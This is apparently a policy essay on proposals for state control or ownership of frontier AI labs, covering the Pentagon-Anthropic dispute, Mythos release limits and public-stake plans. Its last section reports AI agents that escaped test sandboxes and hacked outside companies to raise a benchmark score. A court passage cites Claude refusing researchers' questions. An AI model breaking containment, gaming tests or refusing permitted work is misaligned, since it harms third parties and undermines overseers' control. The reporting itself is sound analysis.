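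The public incidents that Harris and Harris cite are less dramatic. Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data. These cases show that China was trying hard and sometimes succeeding, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The stronger claims come mostly from unnamed sources, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the text, so readers cannot check those claims. Weak security at the labs seems well established, since Aschenbrenner and several other insiders described it independently. The claim that China had got into every lab is a plausible inference from that weak security.

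Unlike the Commission, Harris and Harris argued that the United States had no lead until it secured the labs, because every advance might reach China before it reached the American government. In the scenario they feared, an American lab gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies copy its work and sabotage what remains, and Chinese companies finish building it. Racing faster without better security would only speed this up.

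Their project would therefore begin with a new data center, drawing about a gigawatt of power and built from the start to resist spies and saboteurs. This would be difficult because American data centers depend on Chinese parts, and moving production of those parts to the United States would take years. The project would also work with intelligence agencies to disrupt similar projects abroad, quickly putting new AI capabilities to that use. Safeguards like those on nuclear weapons would prevent any one person or group from controlling the result. The public would eventually get the benefits through what they called an economic "offramp". They left open whether the government should nationalize the labs or hire them under contract.

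They emphasize security against foreign spies more than secrecy from the public, but a project that fed its results into covert operations could hardly publish them. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be impossible to control and say that this question should weigh heavily in any national strategy, but they still want the project to balance research on control against the need for speed. Their evidence that China was pursuing superintelligence is thin. They cite Chinese infrastructure investments of about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, which they say "could be viewed" as a first move toward a national effort.

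One former OpenAI researcher disagreed with Harris and Harris that executives underestimated the spies. He guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because the government would punish weak security only lightly, whereas falling behind would lose them the race to AGI. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. If he was right, the government could change their behavior by punishing weak security more heavily, without building superintelligence itself. Harris and Harris also recommended several steps the government could take without a national project.

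In 2023, chief executives warned that AI could cause human extinction and asked for a regulator. The case for a state project in 2024 and 2025 relied more on warnings from current and former employees that their companies could not protect the AI they were building.

### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". He was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the original project. Wright was describing a race already under way among private companies, and his remark did not commit the government to taking it over.

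Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power over a dangerous technology one person can hold. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and she cites polling in which most Americans were uncomfortable with that. This complicates Aschenbrenner's case, since he offered the nuclear chain of command as the sane alternative to control by a company's chief executive. She also points out that a weapon does harm when a leader orders its use, whereas an AI model may do harm long after its release, when used by people its maker doesn't know.

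On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a large AI program in Wright's department meant to speed up scientific research by building a central AI platform. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is making a digital copy of its main fusion experiment so that researchers can run simulations faster. Argonne National Laboratory is working with Nvidia and Oracle to host two AI supercomputers, and Oak Ridge is to host two more systems, due in 2026 and 2028.

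The government owns the Mission, but it differs greatly from the project Aschenbrenner predicted. It does not merge the frontier labs or move their researchers to a secure site, and companies remain free to develop AGI on their own. Its stated goal is a "national AI scientist platform", which would use AI to study fusion and other scientific problems. The government relies on the companies for much of the hardware, so it works with them as a partner rather than directing them.

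Critics of the Mission object to how it funds research rather than to a state monopoly. They say the administration cut science budgets and then steered money into the program, so researchers had to take up subjects the president favored. Applicants had only six weeks to write proposals, which did not go through peer review. Funded researchers must also produce data that the Mission's industrial partners can use for their own business. Aschenbrenner had wanted the state to take charge of the companies' most valuable secrets, but under the Genesis Mission publicly funded scientists supply data to companies.

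## The Pentagon dispute and Claude Mythos: the state takes control over use and release, 2026

While the Energy Department was treating AI companies as partners in the Genesis Mission, the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic over who could limit the military's use of AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By the end of February 2026 the department had threatened both to commandeer Claude and to blacklist Anthropic.

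### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic gave military users looser terms than its commercial customers. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

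In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, traded draft wording by email from December until early March without reaching agreement.

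That January Amodei also published a long essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and urging democracies to draw a hard line against abuses of AI at home. Unlike most of the earlier warnings, which had given governments a reason to take charge of AI, this one was about what a government might do with it.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

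Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the exception for surveillance by arguing that the law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule out much. He defended the exception for weapons by saying that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle, since they might one day prove critical to national defense, and he had offered to help make the technology more reliable. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

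The department's position also had some merit. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) thought Hegseth's eventual response was illegal, but they granted that a supplier who can restrict a model's use during a military operation creates a single point of failure. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that courts and generals were safer guardians of powerful AI than a chief executive, and Hegseth made the same argument more bluntly when he complained about a veto. The argument does not settle what should happen when a use is legal but the model's builders think the model cannot perform it safely.

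### How the Defense Production Act threat would have worked

President Biden had used the part of the DPA that lets the government collect information. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the act's powers to compel companies. The government regularly uses Title I to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Doing that with Anthropic would have given the military the same Claude on the same terms, only faster, and it did not need faster access.

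Title I also gives presidents the power to compel contracts and the power to allocate services on whatever conditions they think national defense requires. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed copper and aluminum, so its limits are largely untested.

Whether these powers would have been enough depended on what Hegseth demanded. If he had demanded the same Claude model without the contractual limits, the government would have argued that it was buying an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would have answered that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. This mattered because federal rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can override those rules. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was sure to win, but that the broad wording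 on allocation slightly favored the government.

Hegseth might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government force a company to make one. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order in one case. The government would have had a stronger position against Anthropic, because the DPA expressly allows it to compel companies, while the FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure. But forced retraining would have raised the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are a form of speech.

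Noncompliance with a DPA order carries criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court for quick relief. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made the company give in. Anthropic did not give in, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat.

Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that in September Trump cited the act, along with other national security laws, as proof that the government could already rein in threats from AI. In February his defense secretary had threatened to use it to remove safeguards. The act was due to expire in December.

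### The designation and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google from supplying the computing power that Anthropic runs on. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued that day, said the company had heard nothing directly from the department or the White House about the state of the negotiations. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that the American military used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after the ban.

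Within a day, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work, with limits that looked much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it tied the restrictions to laws and policies that the government can change. If they were right, the department objected less to the limits than to a company's power to enforce them.

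Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, while the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other. The first full decision came on August 27, when Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then, the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company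 that criticized it in the press. Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" and violated the First Amendment.

The government also cited the opacity of AI models, as people who fear AI often do. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Justice Department lawyers called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Jennings had argued for federal control in 2023 for much the same reason. But OpenAI's models are opaque too, so opacity does not explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

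The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and so lead to deaths. In the majority's view, the supplier did not need a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent as well.

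The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model instead of the government version. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

The two courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no connection with the company's advocacy of AI safety. The appeals court's account better explains the timing, because Amodei could have ended the dispute by signing before the deadline. But Lin's better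 explains why the order was so severe, because a department that merely disliked the terms could have bought another company's model. On either account, officials acted because they saw Anthropic's caution as a danger, not because AI's makers had called it dangerous.

The California ruling blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, so the department can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials might now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties raised a similar objection in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise to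 develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

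Despite the designation, Anthropic went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays the interview, in which he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

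### Executives discuss nationalization

The dispute led several technology executives to talk openly about nationalization. Alex Karp, who runs the military software supplier Palantir, spoke at a summit held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar job and turned its back on the military, the government would nationalize its technology. Futurism reports that Musk replied "Good point" on social media. Karp was predicting a political backlash to lost jobs and refused military work, and he did not mention any danger that AGI might escape human control.

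Altman came closer to endorsing the idea. He wrote while answering questions on X the weekend after the designation that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he also said he did not know what would happen and that nationalization did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory", though he thought a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. He added that he had felt the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions.

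The idea went back at OpenAI to Brockman's 2017 timeline, but Altman was not offering to hand over the company. In the same session, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She answered "No" and added, "We control which models we deploy." Casey Newton, a host of the *Hard Fork* podcast, thought Altman did not want nationalization, at least not yet, and that a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon might ease the pressure on the whole industry. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

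*Fortune*'s AI editor suggested that using the DPA would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline." That fits Cheng and Katzke's definition, since the state would have controlled the product while investors still owned the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein went further, describing the designation itself as something like the start of a partial nationalization of the industry. Because a blacklist reduces the state's own access to the technology, it is a step toward nationalization only if it frightens other suppliers into accepting the government's terms, which they thought was Hegseth's intention.

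### Mythos and the improvised license

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and limited access to the model because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), an opinion column in Prospect, describes the restrictions on Mythos 5, the version at issue that summer. Anthropic said it was so good at finding exploitable bugs that only members of Project Glasswing would get the most powerful version. The members, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, were to use it to find and patch holes in their own software. Everyone else would get Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general release.

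OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and Vanya Cohen objected in 2019 that withholding a model slows the people working on defenses. Anthropic's plan was better designed because it gave the model to defenders first.

The White House soon asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to anyone else. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that this was apparently because officials worried that people would misuse the model's cyber capabilities and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

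The worry about misuse nearly repeated Anthropic's own account of the danger, though officials did not rely entirely on the company's word. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, were testing Mythos and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it found security flaws. The worry about computing power concerned the government's place in the queue, not danger. A priority order under the DPA could have secured that place by law.

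Anthropic had set the limits on Mythos itself, as physicists had censored their own work in 1940, and the White House asked it not to relax them. The White House had no specific legal authority to block a model's release and had set no threshold for when it would try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked worsening a bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought private companies should not decide alone who gets such capabilities, but objected that officials were making up the rules as they went along.

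The government was now seeking to work with a company it had blacklisted. The White House was reportedly preparing guidance to let agencies use Mythos in the same week that Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic." In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the whole government. The two disputes did differ, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used Claude while the White House wanted more limits on who else could use Mythos, but in both the government wanted the final decision.

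### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

Trump insisted in late 2025 that American AI companies must be free from "cumbersome regulation." According to Prospect, he then floated and dropped an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review new models before release. Instead, companies were to voluntarily give a new "cybersecurity clearinghouse" 30 days to review them. Broadband Breakfast describes the testing under Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, as voluntary and run by the NSA.

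Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The stated reason was a report to the government that users could get around Fable's safeguards, which would give foreign adversaries Mythos's more powerful tools. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

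Of all the government's actions against Anthropic in 2026, this one depended most on the company's own warning. Anthropic had said that the model underlying Fable was too dangerous for general release, so a way around Fable's safeguards meant the company had effectively released that model to the public. In an ordinary product, such a gap would have been left to the company's engineers to fix. Anthropic could dispute how serious the gap was, but it could hardly deny the danger it had warned about.

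Suspending foreigners' access did not fit the danger very well. It did nothing about criminals in the United States, and it shut out defenders in allied countries and any foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. The suspension makes more sense as a measure against rival states. Prospect suggests that companies that decline the voluntary review might face the same treatment, but the timing alone does not show that the government was punishing Anthropic for anything like that.

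In June 2026 Trump's officials suspended access to a model already on sale, whereas Biden's 2023 order had only required companies to report. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have done much the same by revoking a license, but it would have had published standards and independent auditors, and the government acted without either.

The order also gave other countries a reason to avoid American models. Prospect argues that the order strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty", the view that a government should not depend on another country for systems this important. Prospect expects many governments to build on Chinese open models, which they can run on their own machines and which the Commerce Department could not suspend.

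## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies, June to November 2026

In June 2026, while officials were deciding who could use Anthropic's models, politicians on the left and right began arguing that the public should own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a democratic socialist, wanted a 50 percent public stake. President Trump wanted a voluntary "partnership" but did not say how large it should be. OpenAI was discussing a gift of about 5 percent of its shares.

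Shares in an AI company give the public a claim on its profits, which matters if AI makes a few companies immensely rich. Shares with votes also give the public some power over what the company does, which matters if AI is dangerous. Advocates often conflated the two, although a claim on profits does not make a model safer.

### Half of the largest companies

Sanders announced his plan on June 1 in a *New York Times* essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on June 18. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The training threshold is a tenth of the main one in Biden's 2023 order.

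Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving its existing owners' stake. The government would receive the same mix of share classes as everyone else, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued more shares, for instance to pay its staff, would have to give the government an equal number. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

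The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, which would cast their votes. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, but could not pass one alone. It would also appoint as many directors to each board as its shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the bill's other goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

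The president would choose the commissioners from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners were meant to take AI out of the hands of people Sanders calls oligarchs. Republicans controlled Congress when he introduced the bill, so if it had passed then, Trump would have chosen the commissioners from lists written by Republican leaders.

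Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's market value on direct payments and services such as health care. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that this would come to more than $1,000 a person at first. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. Most of the money would therefore have to come from dividends, and companies spending heavily to expand rarely pay large ones.

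The bill bases its case on who created AI's value. Its findings call AI "a public resource" built from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations, and say that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" this work. They do not mention extinction or loss of control. They cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk for their proposals to share the wealth, such as OpenAI's "Public Wealth Fund", not for their warnings. In his essay, Sanders gives one sentence to the fear that AI smarter than people might act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences", and then turns to ownership.

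Sanders wants control as well as money. He told the press that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and the commission's votes would give them some of that ability. But his main argument is that a handful of billionaires should not decide everyone's future, which would be a reason for public control even if AI were harmless. The bill is also not well designed for judging danger. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes one of the seven seats as being for an expert in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so an executive who had left a lab two years earlier would qualify.

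Sanders had no official cosponsors when he released the text, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill under the Constitution. The government normally has to pay for property it takes, and courts might not accept that taking half a company is a tax.

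### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5 percent

On June 5 Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the American public could become "a partner" in the AI companies. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), he argued that the companies would soon be worth so much that a small piece would make Americans "rich", and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. He did not mention danger, an ownership percentage or voting rights. He said he had spoken to all the companies, but Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reports that his remarks surprised some of the leading ones.

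His cabinet had not decided what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to pay into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the government had set up for children. The White House had published no details by July.

In an interview on September 28, Trump flatly rejected nationalizing the frontier labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. But when the interviewers asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He was less open to regulating the labs, and warned in the transcript published by TIME (2026) that companies that ask for regulation risk being put out of business by it.

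Trump had some reason to see government stakes in companies as good investments. By late October, his administration had announced 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them, mostly in fields such as chips, minerals and quantum computing, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government's $8.9 billion investment in the chip maker Intel had been worth as much as $61 billion before dropping to about $41 billion.

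OpenAI had been promoting the idea for longer than either politician. Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, and earlier in 2026 he had mused that AGI might be better as a government project. On July 2 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, and other American developers, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give up similar stakes. None of the three had publicly agreed. Tom's Hardware reported that the proposal was modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

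Nobody had decided whether the government's shares would carry votes. Even with votes, the government could not have imposed much with a 5 percent stake, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held 26 percent of the company and legal control over it. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. The government had bought its stake in Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies, which does not cover AI labs.

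In November OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Five percent of the company would have been worth about $62 billion, but OpenAI and the government had still not announced a deal.

### Warnings about jobs, and a parable about the bomb

The three proposals therefore drew much more on the companies' forecasts of profits and lost jobs than on their warnings about catastrophe. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, complained about the job forecasts in a post on X on June 5. He wrote that he could see why Sanders's proposal appealed to people, because the heads of the leading labs had "told us repeatedly that they will cause massive job loss" (quoted by NewsX). Sacks said the data did not support the forecast. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity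 a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei had both backed away from it as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Sacks thought the forecast had already done harm, and said he could almost support the bill "as a stupidity tax."

He did not support it, because he feared the government more than the labs. He predicted that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, watch Americans on a huge scale, and make benefits depend on approved behavior. But his complaint about the chief executives also applies to their other warnings, because a company that tells people its product will upend their lives gives them a reason to want control of it.

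The argument for public ownership is clearest in the comparison with nuclear weapons. A parable on a16z, the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is set in 1945, as the United States prepares to invade Japan. J. Robert Oppenheimer telephones to say that his employer, the McBombalds Corporation, a private maker of fast food and weapons, has successfully tested a nuclear weapon at its headquarters. No government that believed him would leave the bomb with the company.

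### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, draws that conclusion and welcomes it. He made the case in a column for the news site Zeteo at the end of October and expanded on it in his newsletter on November 2. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that AI's owners are "wielding a weapon of mass destruction" and should get no compensation for it.

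Most of Ackerman's evidence about the danger comes from the labs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and another who resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He also cites a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. As he reads it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats these thresholds as permission to cause any lesser harm. That reading is uncharitable, because laws often reserve the most drastic powers for the worst cases, but the draft does show a company helping to decide how much harm the public must risk before the state can step in.

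If the labs are right about what they are building, private ownership is very hard to defend, but Ackerman is not sure they are right. He calls them "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers" and says outsiders cannot tell whether they are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. His argument from danger holds only if they are building such a machine. If they are merely exaggerating to sell shares, the remedy is to prosecute them, and the public would gain little by seizing an overpriced company.

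The danger also does not show that the government should own the companies. Governments keep nuclear weapons, but most have renounced biological ones. Government ownership is especially hard to reconcile with Ackerman's objection that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State". He calls the DPA the "lever of victory", but the president exercises its powers, and Trump's defense secretary had already threatened to use it against Anthropic's safeguards.

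Many readers at first thought Ackerman's column was a call to bail out the companies. One cited France, which paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that he wanted no such payments. His subheading proposes giving the AI companies' owners "$20 and bus fare," though a court would probably require more.

Two other writers tied nationalization to the labs' finances. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) that the state could build on the models for the public good. They recall that the founders of both labs feared what corporations would do with AI and promised to be different, and they say that the market has turned both labs into ordinary corporations. This argument relies on the founders' warnings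 that profit-seeking companies were the wrong owners for AI, so it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI will kill people.

### The government as owner, customer and regulator

Writing for R Street, Adam Thierer argues against public ownership. He traces the latest calls for it partly to Anthropic's warning about Mythos. He argues that officials who own part of an industry end up protecting it from competition. He relies mainly on Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter put in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn helped to abolish the board because he found that the airlines had captured it.

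Thierer also cites a recent example of a small holding that carries great power, the Trump administration's "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar influence over an AI company would use it to control what the models tell people. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Google and Meta, makes the same point. It adds that a government with billions of dollars in today's leading labs would be tempted to write safety rules that keep new companies out.

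These are good objections to owning the labs for the money, especially since Thierer points out that ordinary taxes could share the wealth without giving officials a seat on the board. They are much weaker against Ackerman's argument. Both praise "permissionless innovation", which is what someone who believes the labs' warnings fears most.

S. Yash Kalash is more sympathetic to public stakes but sees a conflict of interest in them. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), he describes much the same gradual process as Cheng and Katzke, and warns that a government that takes a stake in an AI company becomes its owner as well as its customer and regulator. The government may then hesitate to investigate the company, hold it liable for harm or break it up. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund that the ministries that buy or regulate AI do not control,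 and would cap or suspend the shares' voting rights.

His safeguards would make a stake a reasonable way to share wealth but useless for controlling danger, since a fund without votes cannot stop a release. Sanders's commission would have votes, but it would also hold shares worth trillions of dollars, and a yearly payment to every American would depend on their value. Slowing the companies down for safety might reduce that payment.

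OpenAI's offer raises this problem in a milder form. When the *Financial Times* reported it, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. The government had this power without owning any shares, so a 5 percent stake would have added little to it. But the stake would have given the government a reason to approve releases, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out. Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying the aim was to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration."

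Others thought the pressure came from the government. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), described Trump as "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies." Altman had raised the idea more than a year before the White House began holding up OpenAI's models. That timing is some evidence against Masnick's account, and it also suggests that Altman did not invent the idea to get one model approved. He may well have believed in sharing the wealth and also noticed, by July, how useful the offer had become.

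Kalash calls a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent "political insurance", which fairly describes OpenAI's offer on the terms reported. The company would have given up a small part of its value and almost none of its control. A small holding can still matter, as in the U.S. Steel case, where the government's power came from a veto written into its share. OpenAI is not known to have offered such a veto.

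## The campaign to slow frontier AI, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026 the labs could cite actual incidents when they warned that AI might escape control. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had got out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

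Over the next five months, employees and then chief executives of the leading labs called for slower AI development. Some of the resulting proposals would have let the government stop a model, but it chose to let the companies check themselves.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 and named two of the signers: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own lab.

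OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The company said that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" on ways to do so.

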